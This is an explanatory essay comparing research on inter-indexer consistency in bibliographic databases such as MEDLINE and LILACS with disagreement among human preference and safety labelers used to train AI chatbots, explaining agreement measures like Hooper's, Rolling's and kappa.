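# What Decades of Research on Indexer Disagreement Imply for Human Preference Labels

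## What indexers and preference labelers do

Subject indexing means describing a document by its topics so that other people can find it. An indexer reads a journal article or a book and assigns it a handful of subject terms, and people who search for one of those terms find the document. Since the 1950s, researchers have given the same document to two or more indexers and compared the terms they chose. The results disappointed many in the field. According to the encyclopedia of the International Society for Knowledge Organization (ISKO), the main lesson of these tests is that inconsistency is inherent in indexing.

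Preference labeling is much newer than indexing. A developer of an AI chatbot shows a person two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better; the person's choice is a preference label. Developers also ask people whether a prompt or an answer is harmful or breaks a written policy, and that judgment is a safety label. Developers use both kinds of label to train AI models. As with indexing, people who label the same item often disagree.

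Whether the indexing record can help with this depends on how alike the two jobs are. In *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels measure preferences at all, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) look for precedents in survey research, the psychology of judgment and psychometrics. The parallel with indexing is an inference from how the two jobs work, so this section describes both in some detail.

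### Indexing one medical article

MEDLINE is the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. According to the library, human indexers did all of its subject indexing until 2011. Thelma Charen trained many of them, and her *Indexing Practice and Philosophy* (1986) reproduces the screens for a five-page article on the latency of the acoustic reflex in eighth-nerve tumor. The acoustic reflex is the involuntary tightening of a small muscle in the middle ear in response to a loud sound, and its latency is the delay before the muscle responds. The eighth nerve carries signals for hearing and balance to the brain.

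Indexers start by reading the article. Charen told them to read the title, then every word up to the point where the authors state their purpose, then every section heading. They were to scan the paragraphs in between and note topics, read every word of the conclusion, and check the abstract last for anything missed. The library's indexers got through about four articles an hour. Charen warned them that anyone who had not grasped the point of an article in 10 minutes would not index it any better after 30 or 40.

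Next the indexer decides what the article is about. The library's list of steps, *The MEDLINE Indexing Process*, restricts the choice to subjects that the authors discuss rather than merely mention. Indexers are to leave out implications, suggested future applications, and conclusions that the text does not support. That last rule is hard to reconcile with another in the National Library of Medicine's *Principles of MEDLINE Subject Indexing* (2006), which says the indexer must not interpret or evaluate, because deciding that a text fails to support its conclusion seems to require some evaluation. Deciding whether a subject is discussed or only mentioned also leaves much to the indexer's judgment.

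Finally, the indexer translates those topics into permitted terms. MEDLINE indexers may use only terms from the Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). MeSH is a controlled vocabulary, a fixed list of subject terms that saves searchers from guessing which name for a disease an author used. Around 2009, it held almost 25,000 terms, along with 83 subheadings that narrow a term to one aspect, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Indexing for MEDLINE*. An article on myocardial infarction gets the heading Myocardial Infarction, but Van der Woude syndrome had no heading of its own, so indexers had to describe it by combining other terms.

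For the article on the ear reflex, the indexer entered three subject headings: Neuroma, Acoustic, with a subheading for disordered function; Reflex, Acoustic; and Reaction Time. The indexer put asterisks on the tumor and reflex headings to mark them as the main points. The indexer also ticked check tags, which are routine headings that indexers must consider for every article, for human, male, female, adult, middle age and US government research funding. The words "latency," "tumor" and "eighth nerve" from the title don't appear in the headings. A searcher who knows MeSH will still find the article, but one who doesn't may have to rely on the words of the title.

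### How many terms to give

Indexers differ a good deal in exhaustivity, or how many of a document's topics they cover, as the ear article shows on a small scale. Researchers usually measure exhaustivity by counting terms per document. A National Library of Medicine training slide, *Indexing an article*, gives 10 to 12 MeSH terms as the norm. The international standard for this work, ISO's *Methods for examining documents, determining their subjects, and selecting indexing terms* (1985), opposes any arbitrary limit and bases the number on the information in the document and the needs of users.

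In practice the range is wide. Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023), in *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, looked at 20 MEDLINE records from the year 2000 and found between 4 and 30 human-assigned terms per article. One of the articles, from a nursing journal, dealt with genetic counseling and testing. Its indexer gave it 13 terms:

- the topics Genetic Counseling, Genetic Testing, Informed Consent, Prenatal Diagnosis, Medical History Taking, Prejudice, and Ethics, Nursing;
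- the check tags Humans, Female, Pregnancy, Infant, Newborn (a single tag), Child and Adult.

Eight of these 13 name things that are not in the article's 83-word abstract, so the indexer must have used more than the abstract.

Differences in exhaustivity can make two descriptions look very different even when they don't contradict each other. In the same sample, a human indexer gave a *Lancet* article on hypertensive emergencies 4 terms. An indexing program that Chen and colleagues ran on the article's title and abstract produced those 4 terms and 22 others. Two human indexers with different ideas of how much to cover can differ in the same way, and how much they appear to agree depends heavily on how a researcher scores the pair.

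### Two places where indexers can part ways

F. W. Lancaster, who wrote a standard textbook on indexing, divided the work into two stages. In conceptual analysis, the indexer decides what the document is about and which of its topics deserve a term. In translation, the indexer expresses those topics in the system's vocabulary. ISO counts three stages because it separates establishing the document's subject from identifying its principal concepts, but it acknowledges that the stages overlap in practice. The library itself taught the two-stage version, which is enough to locate disagreement.

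A second indexer of the ear article might decide that it is really about diagnosing the tumor, with the reflex as a test, and choose the subheading for diagnosis. The two indexers would then disagree in conceptual analysis, because they have different ideas of what the article is about. Or the second indexer might agree that the delay of the reflex is a topic, but index it under the MeSH heading Time Factors instead of Reaction Time. In that case the two would understand the article the same way and differ only in translation. Both kinds of disagreement appear in the finished records as a single mismatched term.

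Krarup and Boserup separated conceptual analysis from translation in a 1982 study described in ISKO's encyclopedia. Two sociologists each examined the same 100 sociology documents in full and wrote a title-like phrase for each. Two trained indexers then converted all 200 phrases into the terms of PRECIS, a formal indexing system, without knowing which document a phrase described or which sociologist had written it. A difference between the sociologists' phrases therefore comes from conceptual analysis, while a difference between two renderings of the same phrase can only come from translation. The sociologists were closer to each other than to the existing entries in the British National Bibliography, which were made by indexers without special knowledge of sociology. When the indexers' renderings were compared, an unusually large number of pairs had one description that included the other,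 a sign that detail had been lost in translation.

The division is not perfectly clean. ISKO objects that an indexing language also shapes the conceptual analysis, which seems right, since someone who has worked with MeSH for years presumably reads an article with MeSH headings already in mind. The distinction is still useful for thinking about remedies, because a better vocabulary can do little to help two people agree if they disagree about what they have read.

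### One preference label and one safety label

Suppose a chatbot user writes that a doctor has found an acoustic neuroma, the tumor from the ear article, and asks what happens now. One answer explains that these tumors are benign and usually grow slowly, and compares monitoring, radiation and surgery. A shorter answer acknowledges that the news is frightening and lists questions to take to the next appointment. A labeler reads both and marks the more helpful one.

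Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one labeler, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to a third. Two labelers can therefore see the same merits in two answers and still choose differently, because they are judging by different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as a fault in the measuring instrument and want developers to distinguish it from a real difference in values.

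Preference labeling loosely fits Lancaster's stages. The labeler works out what each answer does well and badly, which resembles conceptual analysis, and then chooses a verdict from the options on the form. If the only options are "first" and "second," a labeler who finds one answer better on the facts and the other better in tone cannot record that.

A labeler may also have no preference. Indexers hardly face this problem, because an article is about something whether or not its indexer has an opinion on it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of generic greetings and routine factual replies, which don't involve anyone's values but still have to be rated. They connect this with the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people, asked the same political question months apart, gave what amounted to random answers. They do not claim that all preference labels are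 like this, and they expect stable judgments where one answer is clearly better.

Suppose two labelers are judging the safety of a chatbot's answer. The user asked which household cleaners should never be mixed, and the chatbot named a dangerous pair and the gas it produces. The developer's policy forbids instructions for making toxic gases but permits advice on household safety. The labelers can disagree about what the answer is, if one sees a sensible warning and the other sees that the warning also explains how to make the gas. Even if both see that it does both, they can still label it differently if the policy has no category for such an answer and each picks the one that seems closest. This second kind of disagreement looks much like an indexer's problem with a topic that has no heading.

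Developers collect preference labels in bulk and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers. Once the reward model predicts people's choices reasonably well, the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. This procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Ghafouri and colleagues call the dominant way to align large language models with human values. The score stands in for a person's judgment on answers that no one has seen, so labelers' habits and misreadings can pass into the chatbot along with their preferences. Developers can also use safety labels to train a reward model or a filter that blocks harmful material.

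### Where the comparison strains

Indexers choose from far more options than preference labelers do. An indexer picks any number of terms from a list of many thousands. A labeler usually picks one of two answers but sometimes gives a rating, such as the 100-point harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues analyze. Two labelers who flip coins will agree on about half of their comparisons, while two indexers who draw terms at random from MeSH will almost never match, so percentages of agreement from the two fields aren't directly comparable. An indexer's list also shows some of the reasoning behind it, while a choice between two answers shows almost none. Two labelers may pick the same answer for opposite reasons and still be counted as agreeing.

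The purpose of the judgment also differs, which probably matters more. An indexer works for future searchers. Lancaster's first rule was to include topics that interest the service's users, provided the document covers them substantively, and ISO likewise asks indexers to keep in mind the questions users may put to the system. How far to take this is an old dispute. Hjørland, in *Subject (of documents)*, contrasts the view that a subject is inherent in the document with the view that people attribute it to the document for a particular use. On the second view, a feminist library should index a book on Napoleon for its information on the women of his time, and a historical library may index the same book differently without either being wrong. Hjørland concludes that we should expect consistency only among indexers who anticipate the same requests or follow the same policy.

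This condition holds for some labeling tasks more than others. A labeler who applies a written safety policy is in roughly the same position as an indexer, and disagreement with a colleague suggests that one of them has misread the item or that the policy is unclear. When the developer asks for personal preferences instead, two labelers may disagree because they want different things from a chatbot, and the indexing tradition offers no reason to train them out of it. Many tasks fall in between, because an instruction to choose the more helpful answer doesn't specify whether the labeler should give her own preference or that of an imagined user.

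MEDLINE indexers needed at least a bachelor's degree in a biomedical science, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Frequently Asked Questions about Indexing for MEDLINE*. In Charen's day, new indexers took a two-week full-time class, after which a senior colleague, called the reviser, checked every journal issue they indexed. All indexers, including outside contractors, attended an orientation each September on the coming year's changes. Preference labelers are a more mixed group. Some are crowd workers who do short tasks on an online platform, and others are doctors, lawyers or programmers whom a developer hires to judge answers in their own field. Findings about trained indexers who shared a manual may apply fairly well to these specialists but much less to crowd workers.

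Indexers used to write for people who search, while labelers supply data to a machine, but this difference has narrowed. Since April 2022, the National Library of Medicine has indexed MEDLINE automatically, with human review of selected records. The library trained its current program, a neural network, on millions of MEDLINE citations from 2007 to 2022, so the terms that indexers chose for searchers, including any inconsistencies, have become training data as well.

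### Why both fields measure agreement

Indexers and labelers mostly can't look up a right answer, so researchers pay more attention to agreement than they would if they could count errors. Lancaster held that no single set of terms is correct for a document, since good indexing depends on how people will use the document. The paper *Semiotics and indexing* goes further and treats an index entry as the record of somebody's interpretation. ISO still holds as an ideal that a document should receive the same terms whoever indexes it, because searchers need to be able to predict where it will turn up. ISO admits that agencies cannot always achieve this. It also recommends testing an index by its search results where possible, but somebody then has to judge which results answer the search.

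Labelers are in a similar position. Developers can check the answer to a sum or run a piece of code, but they can't check the two replies to the frightened patient this way. Instead, they ask several people which reply is better and often train on the majority's choice.

Agreement is a weak substitute for correctness. In library science, William Cooper pointed out as early as 1969 that indexers can be consistently wrong, for instance when they have all learned the same bad principle. Ghafouri and colleagues similarly note that a labeler who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give consistent labels that measure something other than what the developer intended. A whole team with that habit would agree almost perfectly, even when they preferred a survey of treatments for a patient who wanted comfort.

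## How agreement is measured

Studies of indexers mostly use one of two formulas for comparing lists of terms, while studies of labelers usually count the items on which two people gave the same label, sometimes correcting for agreement by chance. Researchers report all these measures as percentages or numbers between 0 and 1, which makes them look more alike than they are.

### Comparing two lists of terms

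Hooper's measure divides the terms that both indexers chose by all the different terms that either of them chose. If one indexer assigns A terms, the other assigns B, and they share C, then:

Hooper = C / (A + B − C)

Subtracting C keeps the shared terms from counting twice. Rolling's measure divides twice the shared terms by the sum of the two counts:

Rolling = 2C / (A + B)

Suppose one indexer gives an article 10 terms, another gives it 8, and 6 of the terms are the same. Hooper's measure divides the 6 shared terms by the 12 different terms used, which gives 50%. Rolling's divides twice the number of shared terms by the 18 terms assigned in total, which gives 12/18, or 67%. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011) report in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency* that most tests have used Hooper's measure.

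For a single document, a reader can calculate either score from the other. Dividing the top and bottom of Rolling's formula by A + B − C gives R = 2H / (1 + H), where R is Rolling's measure and H is Hooper's. The two scores are equal at 0 and 100%. They are furthest apart when Hooper's measure is about 41% and Rolling's about 59%, so a reader who mistakes one for the other can be wrong by up to 17 percentage points.

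Applying the formula to an average Hooper score gives only an upper limit on the average Rolling score. In *Consistency between indexers in the LILAC database*, Moreno Fernández, Izquierdo Alonso and colleagues scored 97 documents that appeared twice in LILACS, a database of Latin American and Caribbean health literature. The mean was 31.6% by Hooper's measure, which the formula would convert to 48%, but the mean by Rolling's measure was 43.2%. Similarly, if indexers agree completely on one document and not at all on another, both measures average 50%, but the formula would convert Hooper's 50% to 67%.

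Both measures also penalize differences in the number of terms indexers assign. If one indexer assigns 10 terms and another assigns 5, Hooper's measure can't exceed 50%, even when all 5 are among the 10. Rolling's can't exceed 67%. Two indexers who assign 9 terms each and share 6 also score 50% by Hooper's measure, although each chose 3 terms the other left out. For the *Lancet* article on hypertensive emergencies, a program's 26 terms included all 4 of the human-assigned terms, but agreement by Hooper's measure is just 15%.

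One way around this is to calculate the overlap separately for each indexer, as a share of that indexer's own terms. If one indexer assigns 10 terms and the other assigns only 5 of those same terms, the results are 50% and 100%, and it's clear that the second indexer stopped sooner.

### What counts as the same term

The formulas leave open when two terms match. Iivonen (1993), in *Johdonmukaisuuden laskeminen tiedon tallennuksen ja haun tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish article on calculating consistency, compared four indexers' terms for a book on industrial disputes at a paper company's mills. In English, they are roughly:

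- first indexer: Strikes, Finland, Wood-processing industry;
- second indexer: Finland, Industrial action, Paper industry, Strikes, Industrial democracy;
- third indexer: Industrial action, Paper industry, Industrial democracy;
- fourth indexer: Labor disputes, Trade union movement.

Four indexers make six pairs, and researchers usually score each pair and take the average. Here four of the six pairs have no term in common, and the average by Hooper's measure is 15.6%. Three of those four pairs include the fourth indexer, who shares no terms with any of the others. Without that indexer, the average is 31.1%.

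Yet all four saw that the book was about disputes. Iivonen then counted concepts instead of terms, treating strikes, industrial action and labor disputes as one concept and the two industries as another. Average agreement rose to 45%, although nobody's view of the book had changed. In Lancaster's terms, counting concepts removes much of the disagreement that arises in translation, but less of the disagreement that arises in conceptual analysis.

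The gap also appeared in an earlier study of indexers from different organizations, Iivonen's *Interindexer consistency and the indexing environment* (1990). Consistency was low overall, but the figure differed clearly depending on whether it was calculated from terms, concepts or broader aspects of the subject.

A researcher who counts concepts has to decide which terms to treat as the same concept. One can merge only synonyms and plurals, or also broader and narrower terms, or even loosely associated terms, and the score tends to rise at each step. Even small choices can change the score a lot. In *Human-competitive tagging using automatic keyphrase extraction*, Medelyan, Frank and Witten compared one person's tags for a paper ("complex systems," "network," "small world") with another's ("theoretical," "small world," "networks," "dynamics"). They removed word endings first, so "network"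 matched "networks" and Rolling's measure came to 57%. Exact matching would have given 29%.

Some researchers give partial credit instead. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva counted half a match when one term was a more specific version of the other, such as "librarians" and "reference librarians." In one of their examples, an indexer with three terms and an indexer with four had one full match and one half match, or 1.5 shared terms. Their Hooper score was 27%, against 17% for exact matches alone. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva gave no credit for "cite frequency" and "impact factor" in the same example, but another scorer might well have counted half a match because an impact factor is calculated from citations.

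Hooper's measure gives the same credit for a match on a document's main topic as for a match on a passing detail. Zunde and Dexter (1969), in *Indexing consistency and quality*, proposed a measure that gives a higher score when indexers agree on the more important terms. It treats a document's description as a fuzzy set, in which each term has a degree of membership that depends on how many indexers chose it.

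A simplified version with fixed weights, 2 for a main topic and 1 for a minor one, shows the effect. Two indexers who assign three terms each and share one get a Hooper score of 20%. If they share the main topic and differ on four minor ones, the weighted score is 2/6, or 33%. If they share only a minor topic and each names a different main topic, it is 1/7, or 14%. In the second case, searchers would find the document for different reasons depending on who indexed it, so the lower score seems right. The drawback of Zunde and Dexter's approach is that a topic most indexers overlooked will count for little, because the indexers' own choices determine which terms are important.

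Medelyan and Witten (2006), in *Measuring inter-indexer consistency using a thesaurus*, gave credit for related terms without asking a person to judge each pair. They represented each indexer's list as a row of numbers, one for every term, and compared the rows using the cosine, a standard measure of similarity. When only exact matches count, the cosine is the number of shared terms divided by the square root of the product of the two list lengths. For lists of 10 and 8 terms with 6 in common, that is 67%, almost the same as Rolling's measure gives. To credit related terms, they gave a value between 0 and 1 to a term that an indexer had not used but that the thesaurus linked to one the indexer had used. "Strikes" could then earn some credit against "labor disputes."

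Medelyan and Witten consider this more accurate and realistic than counting exact matches. It is probably a better guide to whether two indexers understood a document in the same way. But a searcher who types "strikes" may still miss a document indexed under "labor disputes," so the stricter count is more informative for search. Iivonen similarly defends letter-by-letter comparison because a one-character difference changes the results in many search systems.

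### Raw agreement and kappa

A preference or safety label is usually one choice from a short list, so researchers can count how often two raters make the same choice. This rate is called raw agreement. If two raters prefer the same answer in 73 of 100 comparisons, their raw agreement is 73%.

Raw agreement includes matches that would have happened by chance. The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease* gives an example with three observers who each answer yes or no about 100 cases. Observer A says yes to 20 cases and agrees with observer B on 80 of the 100. A also agrees with observer C on 80, but C says no every time. Raw agreement is 80% for both pairs, even though B shares some of A's judgment and C may not have looked at the cases at all.

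Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. If p is raw agreement and e is the agreement to expect by chance, then:

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

To find e, the agreement expected by chance, one multiplies the two raters' shares for each label and adds the results. For A and B, who each say yes to 20% of cases, e is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then 0.12/0.32, or 0.375. For A and C, e is 0.80, the same as their raw agreement, so kappa is 0. Kappa is 1 when raters always agree and negative when they agree less often than chance would predict.

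When two people each choose between two equally likely options, they agree 50% of the time by chance. Raw agreement of 73% then corresponds to a kappa of 0.46, and 63% to a kappa of 0.26. Preference labeling roughly fits this case if the developer shuffles which answer appears first, because each position should then win about half the time.

Adding or removing an answer option changes both raw agreement and kappa, sometimes in opposite directions. The University of York guide describes 94 children who answered a question about coughing twice, once on a form and once in an interview. With "yes," "no" and "don't know" as separate answers, raw agreement was 73% and kappa was 0.41. Merging "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement to 78% but lowered kappa to 0.39. Merging or dropping ties in preference labels could have the same effect.

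For ratings on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Like partial credit for related index terms, it depends on someone's choice of weights. In another of the University of York's examples, a family doctor and a health visitor each rated 366 patients' physical health as poor, fair, good or excellent. Ordinary kappa was 0.13. Weighted kappa was 0.23 with penalties proportional to the distance between ratings, and 0.35 with penalties proportional to the square of that distance. The guide advises researchers to choose the weights before they see the data.

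### Rare labels

Safety labels raise a problem that balanced preference labels mostly avoid, because harmful items may be rare. Suppose two raters each mark 5% of 1,000 chatbot answers as unsafe and give the same label to 92% of them. Their labels then look like this:

| | Second rater: unsafe | Second rater: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: unsafe | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| First rater: safe | 40 | 910 | 950 |
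| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Suppose two raters each mark 50 of the same 1,000 answers unsafe and the rest safe, and they agree on 92% of the answers. Chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95), so their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.16. Of the 90 answers that at least one rater marked unsafe, both marked only 10. A third rater who marked everything safe without reading it would agree with the first on 95% of the answers, more often than the second rater does.

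Indexing researchers have had the same difficulty with terms that indexers seldom use. In LILACS, neither indexer had assigned any secondary terms, such as qualifiers, to 43 of the 97 documents. The average Hooper score for secondary terms was 49.6% when Moreno Fernández and colleagues counted those blanks as perfect agreement, and 9.5% when they left them out.

One weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each label is. The University of York guide derives a formula for this by assuming that raters are equally likely to be right about every item, which it describes as a very strong assumption. If two raters are each right 90% of the time, their raw agreement is 82% whatever the mix of items. By the guide's formula, their kappa is 0.64 if half the items are truly unsafe, 0.25 if 5% are, and 0.07 if 1% are. A developer who fills a test set with clearly harmful examples will therefore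 tend to measure a higher kappa than the same raters would get on ordinary conversations.

A low kappa can reflect a real problem with the labels even when it is low because unsafe items are rare. When 5% of items are unsafe, a rater who is right 90% of the time marks 14% of them unsafe, and about two-thirds of those are false alarms. An "unsafe" label from this rater is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be if unsafe items were common, even though the rater is equally accurate in both cases.

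### Why 48% and 73% cannot be ranked

Suppose the indexers of a database average 48% by Hooper's measure and a group of labelers agree on 73% of comparisons. The higher figure doesn't show that the labelers are more consistent, because labelers choosing at random would agree on 50% of comparisons, while indexers choosing at random would almost never agree. Two indexers who each picked 10 terms at random from 27,455 headings, a list about the size of MeSH, would share one term in about every 275 documents.

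One could try to put both groups on the same scale by treating every heading as a yes-or-no question. The indexers with 10 and 8 terms, 6 of them shared, would then agree on 99.98% of the headings, almost all of them headings that neither used. Kappa corrects for this and comes to 0.67, the same as Rolling's measure, because the two are practically identical with a vocabulary this large. By kappa, the indexers now look more consistent than the labelers. A Hooper score of 48% converts to at most 65% by Rolling's measure, or a kappa of about 0.65, whereas 73% agreement between labelers is a kappa of 0.46.

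This second ranking, inferred from the formulas, is no more reliable than the first. Indexers don't choose evenly from the whole list of terms. A MEDLINE indexer could often match a colleague on the check tag for humans without opening the article. Moreno Fernández and colleagues found their duplicates by searching for the term Mexico, so nearly every pair shared that term, and they acknowledge that consistency would have been lower without it. Indexers also lose points when the lists they write differ in length, which can't happen to labelers who must choose one of two answers. Labelers who see mostly close calls will agree less often than those who see a good answer beside a terrible one.

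Even a single statistic can mislead when the material changes. In *Reliability and type of consumer health documents on the World Wide Web*, the same two raters judged web pages as reliable, unreliable or impossible to determine. They agreed on 65% of one set of pages (kappa 0.42) and 66% of another (kappa 0.30).

### Comparisons that remain useful

Comparisons within one study are safer if the researcher uses the same measure and counts matches the same way throughout. In the University of York's survey of children, kappa was at least 0.80 for both questions about smoking but ranged from 0.10 to 0.62 for questions about coughing. The children were also more consistent about coughing in the past two weeks than about coughing since Christmas. A researcher can use these differences to identify questions that need work without deciding whether a kappa of 0.62 is acceptable.

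In LILACS, documents with more terms tended to have lower consistency. The correlation was −0.27 by Hooper's measure and −0.28 by Rolling's, so the choice of formula barely affected it. *Indexing consistency in Information Science Abstracts* (Sievert and Andrews, 1991) reports the same tendency in a different database. Iivonen's view is that studies using different formulas can't be compared directly, but the main directions of their results are still visible across the literature.

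Differences in kappa between topics can also be misleading. Kappa may be lower for labels about weapons than for labels about insults because weapons come up less often. Researchers can guard against this by reporting, alongside kappa, raw agreement and the share of items each rater flagged. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva list other differences that prevent direct comparison of indexing studies, including the indexers' experience, the kind of document, and whether the indexers knew they were being studied. A before-and-after test of a remedy must also keep these factors constant.

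The direction of an effect can therefore be compared between indexing and labeling, but its size generally can't. If clearer instructions raise agreement in both fields, that is evidence that they help both indexers and labelers. But for the indexers with 10 and 8 terms, sharing a seventh term would raise Hooper's measure from 50% to 64%, while two labelers would need 14 more matching choices in every 100 comparisons for the same 14-point gain.

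## Documents indexed twice in working databases

Database staff sometimes index the same document twice by accident. Two libraries that contribute to one database may each enter their own copy of a report, or staff may not notice that an article is already there because its title was misprinted. Researchers who find such pairs can compare the work of two indexers who had their usual tools and deadlines and didn't know that anyone would check their consistency.

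Two records of the same document can be very different. *Search strategies to identify reports on "off-label" drug use in EMBASE* describes an article on the drug colchicine that appears twice in Embase, a biomedical database. The article has 10 subject headings under its correct title, "Colchicine in dermatology," and 56 under a wrong one, "Dosages and administration." Agreement by Hooper's measure is at most 18%, the figure if all 10 headings are among the 56.

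Finding enough pairs for a study takes work. Moreno Fernández and colleagues found their 97 pairs in LILACS, the Latin American and Caribbean health database, by sorting 8,547 records alphabetically and going through them by hand. About 2% of the records were duplicates.

### MEDLINE

The largest of these studies, *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE* (Funk and Reid, 1983), compared the two sets of terms for 760 articles that MEDLINE's indexers had indexed twice. The articles came from 42 journal issues, about 18 per issue, which suggests that whole issues were indexed twice. If so, the sample is probably more typical of the database than a collection of articles with misprinted titles would be.

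*12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) lists Funk and Reid's scores by Hooper's measure. Agreement was 74.7% for check tags, the routine headings for categories such as species, sex and age group. It was 56.6% for places, 48.2% for main headings (all the other MeSH headings), and 55.4% for all three groups together. At 48.2%, two indexers who each gave an article 10 main headings would typically share six or seven of them.

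Funk and Reid thought MEDLINE probably represented the state of the art in manual indexing, because of its vocabulary, quality control and highly trained indexers. They also compared finished records, and senior staff checked the work of new indexers, so agreement before checking may have been lower. Smaller studies listed by Mork and colleagues found 46% agreement on 16 articles in 1968 and 48% on 100 articles in 1975, again for headings and check tags together.

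Check tags probably scored highest partly because indexers had to answer yes or no to each one for every article. But there are only a few dozen check tags, so some of the agreement is probably due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain the agreement on places, because there are many more to choose from. A more likely reason is that an article usually states where a study took place, whereas an indexer has to judge which topics it discusses.

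The indexing figures suggest that safety labelers will agree more often on a narrow question with a visible answer, such as whether a reply names a specific chemical, than on whether the reply is harmful. A researcher testing this inference would have to allow for chance agreement on both questions.

Funk and Reid also found that indexers were more consistent about central concepts than about peripheral points. The size of the gap is a little uncertain, because Moreno Fernández and colleagues give MEDLINE's score for main terms as 61.1%, while Mork and colleagues list it as 48.2%. The higher figure is probably Funk and Reid's score for central-concept headings, a category that Mork and colleagues mention but leave out of their list. If so, agreement was about 13 percentage points higher on central headings than on main headings in general. Two indexers of the article on the ear reflex would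 then be more likely to agree on the tumor and the reflex, its two starred headings, than on Reaction Time.

Agreement fell when Funk and Reid counted a heading together with its subheading, because indexers then had to choose both the same way to match. Two indexers of the ear article who gave the tumor heading different subheadings would match on the heading but not on the combination. Agreement on subheadings was also higher when Funk and Reid counted them as "floating" terms, apart from any heading, than when they counted them as attached to one.

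The priority the library gave the journal, the language of the article, and its length made no difference to how well indexers agreed. A longer article offers more topics to choose from, but MEDLINE's indexers learned to read only a few parts closely, such as the title and the conclusion, and these aren't necessarily longer in a longer article.

Consistency varied with subject matter. Terms for anatomy, organisms, and chemicals and drugs appeared more often than expected in articles with high consistency, while terms for techniques and equipment, psychiatry and psychology, physical sciences, and health care appeared more often in those with low consistency. The headings for an article on zinc in the livers of rats are fairly obvious, but an article on nurses' attitudes to discharging patients could reasonably go under several overlapping ones. Funk and Reid scored whole articles, so the result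 doesn't establish that the psychiatric terms themselves caused the mismatches.

Researchers can't repeat Funk and Reid's study on new MEDLINE articles, because a program now indexes them and people review only about a third of the records. *Automated indexing in MEDLINE and the Medical Text Indexer (MTI), 2000–2025* (Giustini, Amar-Zifkin and colleagues, 2026) still cites Funk and Reid on disagreement among human indexers.

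### Three other databases

Sievert and Andrews studied duplicates in Information Science Abstracts, which covers the literature on libraries and information. Mean consistency by Hooper's measure was 48.1%, according to Moreno Fernández and colleagues, but hardly any documents scored near that average. The two records matched completely for almost half of the documents and had nothing in common for almost as many.

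Indexers for this database gave each document one main heading and one or two subheadings from a very small vocabulary. Sievert and Andrews suggest that this may explain the split. So few terms leave little room for partial agreement. If both indexers assign two terms, for example, their Hooper score can only be 0, 33% or 100%. An indexer who picks a different main heading will probably also pick different subheadings, which turns one disagreement into a complete mismatch.

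Preference labels are an extreme case of this, since two labelers who each make one choice either match or don't. Very different situations can therefore produce the same average. Raw agreement of 73% could mean that labelers always agree on 46% of the comparisons and choose at random on the rest, or that on every comparison each labeler has an 84% chance of choosing the more popular answer. A developer would need more than two labels per comparison, or repeated labels from the same people, to tell these apart.

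In a study published in 2000, Leininger found 60 documents that had been indexed twice in PsycINFO, a database of psychology literature. For Leininger's study, Moreno Fernández and colleagues report an overall mean consistency between indexers of 50.4% by Hooper's measure and 60.8% by Rolling's. For main terms alone, the figures were 43.2% and 56.1%.

Small differences between these databases probably mean little. In LILACS, individual Hooper scores had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If PsycINFO's scores varied as much and its 60 pairs were a random sample, the margin of error on the mean would be about 6 points. PsycINFO's 50.4% and the 48.1% for Information Science Abstracts are therefore practically the same.

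Consistency does seem lower in LILACS than in MEDLINE, with an overall mean of 31.6% by Hooper's measure. For main terms alone, consistency was 36.6%, or 48.6% by Rolling's measure. Moreno Fernández and colleagues compared their results for main terms with MEDLINE's 61.1%, but if that figure covers only central concepts, MEDLINE's 48.2% for main headings is a fairer comparison. The gap by Hooper's measure would then be about 12 points instead of 24.

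Secondary terms in LILACS look more consistent than main terms only because the scores include documents to which neither indexer gave any secondary terms. Leaving those documents out lowers the Hooper score for secondary terms from 49.6% to 9.5%. Neither indexer used limits, one kind of secondary term, in 72 of the 97 pairs, and leaving those pairs out lowers the score for limits from 76.3% to 8.2%.

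In more than half of the pairs where at least one indexer used a secondary term, the two indexers had no secondary term in common. Moreno Fernández and colleagues could not tell whether the earlier studies of MEDLINE and Information Science Abstracts had counted a pair as a match when neither indexer used a secondary term, so the three databases can't be safely ranked on secondary terms. The same problem would arise with safety labels if labelers could leave the category of harm blank.

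### When the indexers work for different institutions

LILACS is a joint project of 27 countries and almost 600 libraries, which all use the same thesaurus in three languages. This let Moreno Fernández and colleagues compare pairs of records from the same country with pairs from different countries. The median Hooper score was 50% for same-country pairs and 17% for different-country pairs. For main terms alone, the medians were 50% and 25%. The same-country pairs were about as consistent as the average pair in PsycINFO or Information Science Abstracts, so the low overall score for LILACS seems to come largely from the different-country pairs.

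Agreement is similarly low between large national institutions. *A Study of Indexing Consistency Between Library of Congress and British Library* (Tonta, 1991) compared the subject headings that catalogers at the two libraries had assigned to 82 titles on library and information science published in 1987. Both libraries used the Library of Congress Subject Headings, a controlled vocabulary. Consistency by Hooper's measure averaged 16% for exact matches and 36% for partial ones, so the catalogers evidently often came close to each other's headings without choosing the same ones.

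Reich and Biever (1991), in *Indexing Consistency*, give more detail on how indexers can share a vocabulary and still differ. Britain's Commonwealth Agricultural Bureaux (CAB) published a thesaurus of 48,000 terms in 1984, and the US National Agricultural Library adopted it the next year with some changes. Reich and Biever compared the terms that the two organizations had given to the same 185 articles from an agronomy journal and 51 from a journal on animal physiology and nutrition, all from 1986.

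Agreement was 24% for the agronomy articles and 45% for the others. Reich and Biever used the formula for Rolling's measure, so these figures are higher than Hooper scores would be. Their average term counts imply about 13% and 29% by Hooper's measure.

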